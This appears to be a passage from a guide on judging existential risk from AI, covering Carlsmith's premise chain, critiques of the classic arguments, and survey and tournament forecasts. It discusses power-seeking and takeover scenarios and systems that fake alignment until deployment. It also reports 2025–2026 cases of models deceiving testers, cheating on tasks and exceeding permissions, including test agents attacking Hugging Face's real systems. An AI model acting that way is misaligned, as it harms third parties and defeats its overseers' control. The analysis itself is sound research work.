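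A funder who can't tell which kind of estimate they have can pay for research before committing. In the worked example in powers of ten, choosing the speculative cause straight away had an expected value of 27. Learning the true value of both causes first, then choosing the better one, would raise that to about 34. Jack_S makes a similar point about AI, arguing that good research on an uncertain but possibly enormous risk is especially valuable because it can redirect many other people's work. The benefit depends on how much the research can reveal, and the most speculative risks rank highest partly because they are so hard to learn about.

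## How arguments for AI risk turn into a credence

Most estimates of AI risk come from arguments, which people turn into numbers in two main ways. They can break one argument into a chain of steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Or they can collect separate arguments and adjust the odds for each one. When done carelessly, the first method tends to give a figure that is too low, and the second tends to give one that is too high.

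### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out a chain of premises for one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately represent how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

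| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
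| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and that ordinary tests should catch many failures. But a system might behave well only until it is deployed, and competing developers might release systems they know to be risky. On premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale is far from a total loss of human control.

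In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. In the original version, he tried low and high values for each premise and got totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. His credence is therefore easily changed, and the claim it belongs to is still somewhat imprecise, though far more precise than a one-paragraph story of an AI takeover.

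If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% instead of Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, and the catastrophe killed everyone, their billion-dollar AI grant would save 4 million present lives in expectation, compared with 250,000 for malaria nets. Even at Carlsmith's low figure of 1%, the grant would be expected to save more present lives than the nets.

### Splitting a claim into stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays were the main early source of arguments for AI risk, rejects this way of estimating. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing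 the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

Silver may have been right to start with a low figure. He more likely erred in the later stages, because a candidate who has won four of them is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. People find it hard to change their minds enough about an event they are only imagining. They also tend to forget that an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If someone gives every stage 80%, the total is 26% with six stages and 1.2% with twenty.

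Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. He considered an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an especially bad case. It split the chances of reviving a frozen person into about 30 events. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) agreed that people can misuse the method. A commenter on a forum post called *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* asked whether the fallacy was splitting a claim into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. The fallacy must be the mistakes, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. But the commenter doubted that anyone could adjust each of 30 estimates for all the ones before it.

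Carlsmith anticipated most of this. He states each credence on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if a premise were false. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

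Fairly small errors of the kind Yudkowsky describes could still change the answer. Raising Carlsmith's estimates for premises 3, 4 and 5 by 15 percentage points each would bring the total to 12%, and lowering them by the same amount would bring it to 1.5%. The multiple-stage objection gives a reason to expect that his estimates are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

The number of stages is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but adds a separate condition, that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Someone who added that condition to Carlsmith's chain at 80% would cut the total by a fifth. They would then have to raise their credence in a later premise to avoid counting the same doubt twice, because a system with that knowledge is better able to pass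 its tests and misbehave afterwards.

People who judge a whole story at once can make the opposite mistake, because extra detail often makes a story more believable even though each detail is one more thing that has to be true. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises can hide how much an argument assumes. Someone who hears the story of an AI takeover and gives it a 30% chance can check that figure against Carlsmith's six premises, which would need credences of about 82% on average to produce it. Anyone who doubts premise 3 or 5 has to be nearly certain of the others or lower the total.

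*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that listing many possible routes to a disaster can also inflate an estimate of its probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the right figure for each route is 3%, the total is 26%. Few people can tell a 3% scenario from a 10% one by intuition, so an estimate based on a long list of routes is no more reliable than one based on a long list of stages.

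### A pile of weak arguments

Many people who worry about AI have several reasons, none of which would persuade them alone. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists ten, with counterarguments. The first is a chain of three claims: that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, that they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that they will make the systems capable enough to get their way.

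Someone who relies on several separate arguments can lose one and keep most of their confidence, while someone who relies on a single elaborate argument may have to rethink everything when one new fact undermines it. Outside mathematics and the hard sciences, a single argument that looks strong is often weaker than it seems.

Arguments are easiest to combine using odds. A prior of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Each argument multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the argument's evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A weak argument with a ratio of 1.5 alone raises the credence from 2% to only 3%. Five independent arguments of that strength multiply the odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and raise the credence to 13%.

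The five arguments may not be independent. Suppose a shop has shortened its hours, lost two assistants, let its shelves run low and stopped advertising. These look like four signs that it is about to close, but roadworks outside the door could explain all of them. Similarly, several arguments for AI risk may depend on the assumption that developers will build systems that pursue goals of their own. If all five depend on that assumption and add nothing beyond it, they support no higher credence than a single argument would, and the credence should be 3%.

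Five arguments are also weaker evidence if someone went looking for them. Suppose twenty considerations bear on a claim, and each has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each favourable one then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An advocate looks through all twenty and reports five that favour the claim. He would find at least five almost every time if the claim were true, but also about 95% of the time if it were false, so his list has a ratio of only about 1.05. If the other fifteen considerations turn out to count against the claim, the credence should fall to about 1 in 2,800.

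Having only weak arguments for a claim is sometimes a reason to doubt it. If a drug cured most patients, a large trial would show it, so a company that offers only testimonials after such a trial has given a reason to think its drug doesn't work. Suppose a strong argument had an 80% chance of appearing by now if a claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false. The absence of a strong argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which cancels most of the effect of five weak arguments.

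| Five arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5 | Combined ratio | Credence from a 2% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.6 | 13% |
| All dependent on one assumption | 1.5 | 3% |
| Selected by an advocate from twenty considerations | 1.05 | 2.1% |
| Independent, but a strong argument should have appeared | 1.7 | 3.3% |

For AI risk, the last row depends on what kind of strong argument could have been available. Nobody could have observed a takeover by systems that didn't yet exist, so the lack of such an observation means little. Researchers might have found a precise account of how training produces dangerous goals, so a long search without one should lower a believer's credence somewhat. As in Garfinkel's slot machine example, a risk can also keep its place in the ranking because nobody can resolve the uncertainty about it.

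### The classic arguments and their replacements

In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) examined the arguments that first drew effective altruists to AI. The simplest is that AI will transform the world and so must be a good thing to work on. Garfinkel replied that people may have little leverage over an important change. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done very little that would foreseeably improve the world today.

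He then considered some more concrete worries. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but hardly anyone had studied this, and even a mid-sized war might not affect the far future. Early decisions about AI might lock in bad institutions, but few decisions in history have lasted for centuries and had effects that people could have judged in advance. A powerful AI system might also cause an accident that derailed civilisation.

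The accident argument came mainly from Yudkowsky's essays and from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the typical scenario, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to achieve that goal.

Garfinkel doubted that this scenario matched how people build AI. He saw no clear reason to expect such a sudden jump. In machine learning, developers shape a system's behaviour as it becomes more capable, rather than building a powerful system first and then giving it a goal. Systems had also learned to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, and he didn't see why human preferences should be so much harder to learn. He added that few critics had gone through the published arguments point by point,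 and that most of the arguments predated the rise of deep learning.

He nevertheless ranked AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above" most other areas. He knew of no cause that offered much assurance of improving the long-run future, and he thought fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with that aim. A cause can rank first even when the arguments for it are weak, if the arguments for other causes are weaker.

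*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview that covers the same points in more detail. 80,000 Hours, which produced it, reported that Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given how many careers and donations they had influenced. His criticisms applied to the arguments as they stood at the time, when other people were already offering different arguments.

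*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) traces how these arguments changed. Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in capabilities, which, according to the paper's summary, would allow one system to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump and argued that people could lose control of the future gradually. Others moved to risks such as misuse or war, which don't involve an AI system with bad goals.

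Garfinkel had warned that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, it may be defending a conclusion it has already chosen. He called this "justification drift". Carlsmith replied that he and others he knew had held a fairly constant central thought, that advanced artificial agents would be powerful and might have reasons to disempower people. He said a sudden jump was never essential to it.

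Each description fits part of what happened. Showing that a conclusion needs fewer assumptions strengthens the argument for it. Suppose someone gave a sudden jump a 20% chance and thought it would lead to catastrophe in a quarter of cases, for a total risk of 5%. If they later decide that gradual progress, which has the other 80% chance, would also lead to catastrophe in 15% of cases, the total rises to 17%. Moving from runaway machines to great-power war replaces one danger with another, so the new argument, even if it is good, doesn't fix the flaws in the old one.

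People who lost faith in the classic scenario should therefore have lowered their credence in it, then raised their overall credence only as far as the new arguments justified. If five independent arguments had raised their credence from 2% to 13%, rejecting one should have lowered it to about 9%. The published record doesn't show how many people made this adjustment. But a community relied for years on arguments whose gaps few had examined in print, which is a reason to check the new arguments more carefully.

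### General and specific arguments

Some of the confusion about this shift comes from mixing specific arguments with general ones. A specific argument, such as Carlsmith's, describes how a catastrophe would happen. A general one might be only that transformative AI could arrive this century and that influencing it is among the best ways to improve the long-run future. The general claim is more likely to be true because it holds in many different scenarios.

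A critic who refutes the paperclip story therefore hasn't refuted the general case. But the general case gives little guidance about what to fund. Someone who accepts it might reasonably campaign against AI in weapons, work on laws against misuse or study how to train systems to follow human intentions. To justify a grant for the last of these, a supporter needs to argue that systems will otherwise act against those intentions in ways that matter, and that the research would help. The grant's expected value depends on the credence in this more specific claim, so a supporter who defends only the general claim hasn't yet justified the grant.

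### Gaps in the basic case

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) took the argument seriously and tested it. She summarised it in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then listed gaps in each step and described what the world might look like if each gap mattered.

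Her main complaint about the first step is that "goal-directed" covers very different kinds of system. One that chooses whatever best advances a fixed goal has a reason to seize anything useful, while one that follows thousands of rules for tidying a house may reliably tidy it without ever looking for new ways to do so. Businesses want software that gets results, but have little use for software that does so by alarming methods. Commercial pressure may therefore lead only to systems that are somewhat goal-directed, which bears on Carlsmith's premises 2 and 3.

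Grace disputes the second step, arguing that an AI system's values may only need to be close to human ones. People's values differ, and most people don't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as worthless. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out one component of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child working from memory might do but a system trained on photographs almost never does. Her comparison applies to systems that learn human values roughly right, and she accepts that it fails if training produces a system that only pretends to share them.

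On the third step, Grace thinks people overestimate what individual intelligence achieves. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, whereas an average person today can buy drinks from across the world. Most human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to match it alone. This is a good objection to a sudden takeover by a single system, but a weaker one against very large numbers of AI systems working together, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

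She also runs the argument again with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match human welfare, and they gain power beyond any individual's. They cause real problems but haven't ended civilisation, so the argument needs a further premise that is true of AI and false of corporations. The most likely candidate is that AI systems, unlike corporations, don't consist of people who can refuse orders, leave or report a crime. Anyone who adds that premise has to defend it, and how well it holds depends on how much of an organisation's work machines take over.

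Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a related gap: a system may want power, but not enough to destroy humanity. A state that seeks power doesn't usually wipe out every rival, and it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. This counts against extinction more than against Carlsmith's premise 5, which requires only that people lose power permanently, as they can when their country survives conquest but never regains its independence.

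Nearly all the gaps Grace identifies depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how strongly the market favours goal-directed systems and how much goal-directedness would be dangerous. That is a reason to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### Arguments against existential risk from AI

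Arguments that dismiss the risk need the same examination. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues took three that often appear in the media, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, and judged all three inadequate. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge. Because the premises are written out, readers can check the verdicts themselves.

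According to the *distraction argument*, talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to present harms has held steady or grown. California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it better. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. The distraction argument may matter to someone deciding what to say or fund, but even if it were sound, it would give no reason to change one's credence in a catastrophe.

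According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or greed. If so, people could prevent the danger by dealing with those failings, and there would be little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every bad decision counts as a failing, the premise is true of all technology and explains nothing. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying such takeovers.

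The *checkpoints argument* bears on the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to this argument, a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could stop. People would have to build it, automate the economy that supplies its power and chips, give it access to dangerous weapons and then fail to switch it off. In Steven Pinker's version, people can avoid the threat of a doomsday computer by not building one.

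Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could persuade, hack or copy itself past the later checkpoints, and that competition makes the earliest one unreliable. The point about competition has evidence to support it, since no leading AI laboratory joined the 2023 pause. The point about the later checkpoints relies mostly on defining a superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything. That definition doesn't answer Grace's question about how intelligence turns into power, so her doubts apply to this rebuttal as well as to the case for AI risk.

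The checkpoints argument is also a chain, so the multiple-stage objection applies to it. If people had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each of five checkpoints, it would get past all of them only 3% of the time. But the chances aren't independent, because a race that leads people to ignore one warning will probably lead them to ignore the next. The argument as written also shows only that people could stop the system, not that they would.

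Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean extinction and describe Carlsmith's scenarios as ending in extinction. But his chain of premises ends with permanent human disempowerment. Extending it to extinction would require another premise and lower the total probability. Critics and supporters can easily end up arguing about different outcomes, since evidence that AI is unlikely to kill everyone may have little bearing on whether people will stay in charge.

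### What AI systems have done since 2025

When the arguments from 2018 to 2022 were made, there was little evidence from how AI systems behaved. More came in 2025 and 2026, when AI models in tests deceived people, cheated on tasks and exceeded their permissions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

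Test results need the same discount as a list of favourable arguments. Testers often design situations to provoke bad behaviour, and a team that tries enough of them will find some even in a fairly safe model. How often the behaviour occurs and how contrived the situation was therefore matter more than whether it occurred at all. This doubt applies less to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody had set out to have the agents attack a real company. But the incident began with a task that involved hacking, so it isn't evidence that agents doing ordinary office work would do the same.

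This record clearly supports Carlsmith's first two premises. Systems that plan and carry out long tasks now exist, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build them. The record also makes less likely one possibility Grace described in 2022, that people would mostly want tools that turn an input into an output and agents would play little part. It is harder to say whether any system has all the abilities premise 1 requires, at the level it requires.

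The incident gives premise 3 some support, because a leading developer with strong reasons to prevent an attack on another company hadn't trained or contained its agents well enough to do so. But the premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and a single failure doesn't measure that difference. The incident is at most a very small example of what premise 4 describes, since the agents were in a test rather than in commercial use and the harm was far below $1 trillion. Carlsmith expected warnings of this kind before anything that large, and he doubted premise 4 partly because people might respond to them well.

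Premise 5 remains almost untested. People noticed the attack and OpenAI moved to contain its agents, which shows that this loss of control was temporary. But one would expect an early, contained failure whether safety measures were going to keep pace with AI or later systems were going to escape them, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. No test can settle premise 6, because it is partly a judgement about what makes the future valuable.

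If someone now treats Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keeps his other figures, the total rises from 5% to about 10%. Also raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% makes it 15%. Even certainty about the first four premises would bring the total only to 38% if the credence in premise 5 stayed the same. That credence should probably change too, since $1 trillion of damage by AI systems would be evidence that people are bad at controlling them.

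## How far estimates of existential risk can be trusted

Carlsmith got totals of about 1% to 40% by varying his own premises. Other people's estimates of AI risk differ by far more. Most come from surveys or individuals, but some come from a tournament whose organisers hoped experts and forecasters would reach agreement through debate.

### The main published estimates

*Superforecasters* are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with superforecasters and a group of experts. Rose Hadshar reports their median forecasts for AI in a post written with FRI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the spread around those medians in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

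AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) covers the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The most recent estimate in the table is from Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

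| Estimate | When people gave it | Who | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* (history) | 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" | Within 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| XPT (history) | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| XPT (history) | 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | Median 3%, quartiles 0.25% and 12% |
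| AI Impacts (history) | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI researchers, 1,489 across three versions of the question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.2% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | One safety researcher | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |

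The rows marked as history show what people thought at the time and shouldn't be taken as current opinion. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even the latest AI Impacts survey was published more than 18 months after its responses were collected.

FRI now also runs a regular panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek. Bloomberg called FRI's polling the best attempt it knew of to forecast AI. Bloomberg's own view was that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are still worrying.

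Several estimates of existential risk from AI are 10%, but they refer to different events. Ord's estimate covers a century and includes futures in which people survive, whereas Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies within a decade. A 10% risk in every decade would amount to a 65% risk over a century. Geoffrey Hinton also said that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and reported the same figure. The models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

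The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. People favour round numbers, and only 51% of the researchers in the later survey gave 10% or more. If another 2% of them had said 5%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Survey estimates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts got replies from about 10% of the researchers it invited, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the 2023 question, with a median of around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

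Estimates can depend even more on how the outcome is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. In XPT, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

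### A tournament to produce agreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts by Bridget Williams's count. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that together they would converge on good answers. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams. They could win money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

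A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback comes slowly and good early signs are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how accurate those predictions were. If the others are careful and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to work out the right answer.

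Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than a group with neither incentive. The method works less well if everyone shares a bias, because it rewards people for predicting that bias.

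The tournament didn't produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

| Group (median forecasts) | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
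|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. This is a weak reason to trust the lower estimates, since the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher because they predicted each other well, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

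The superforecasters also ranked the risks differently from Ord. He put the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, but they put AI's extinction risk at only five times as high. They thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Ord rated engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas they thought nuclear war seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. His figures cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that doesn't obviously explain the reversal. A funder choosing between biosecurity and nuclear security would get opposite answers from the two sets of estimates.

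Despite these lower estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests neglectedness as an explanation, since the superforecasters may have thought that AI was underfunded compared with nuclear risk, even if it deserved less money in total.

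### Why the two sides stayed apart

Some of the reasons were practical. Participants commenting on FRI's announcement described waiting over a week for replies, reading hastily written notes and losing motivation. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

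The format does not fully explain the disagreement, though. In the teams' notes, which Hadshar summarises, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to reach them. Worried participants listed possible methods, such as engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that a system might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument is much weaker against a permanent loss of human control than against extinction.

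People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Since these dangers have little in common, part of the difference between people's estimates must come from how they judge unfamiliar risks in general.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked respondents to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Estimates rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold.

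The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to find *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements reflected differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

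Evidence that both sides interpret in the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. Suppose something happens by 2030 that both agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The worried group should move from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 would raise the sceptics' estimate to the worried group's original 20%. The two sides will therefore probably still disagree widely in 2030 unless something dramatic happens or one side changes how it interprets the evidence.

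### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Everyone underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
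| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the ratio is probably nearer to 3. That still favours the experts' forecasts of how fast AI will improve.

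Across all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, although taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

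FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the record doesn't favour either side on extinction. A superforecaster who underestimated AI progress should probably now expect AGI sooner, which could raise their estimate of extinction risk. But on the superforecasters' own conditional forecast, even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise the risk only to about 1%.

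More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Humanity's survival to 2030 would hardly favour either group's extinction forecasts, because both put the probability of extinction by then very low.

### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide government policy. They say that if someone gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on the number without asking for the evidence. A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and they think all of them fail for AI.

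The *inductive* route estimates risk from how often similar events have happened. An insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and changing which drivers count as similar might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

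The *deductive* route relies on a trusted model of how the event would come about. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes can give exact odds of catching a suspect because he knows the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Asteroid risk is a real example. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates don't show whether people would lose control.

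The remaining route is *subjective*, in which a forecaster makes a judgement and asks others to trust it because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI takeovers, and that a record can't show who is right about very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the higher score. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

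The problem is much smaller if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then affects them in nearly the same way. Under the logarithmic rule, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if all concerned events with true probabilities below 1%. A forecaster's record can also be checked by counting how many of the predicted events happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and those estimates are right, three should happen on average, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Counting can therefore show that someone generally overestimates rare events, but not whether they are wrong about AI, since nobody can collect 300 questions that resemble an AI takeover.

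Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In the XPT forecasting tournament, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster unsure between several small probabilities does best by reporting the mean, which can be far above the median. Reporting the mean isn't an error when the estimates are used to rank causes, because an expected value calculation needs it.

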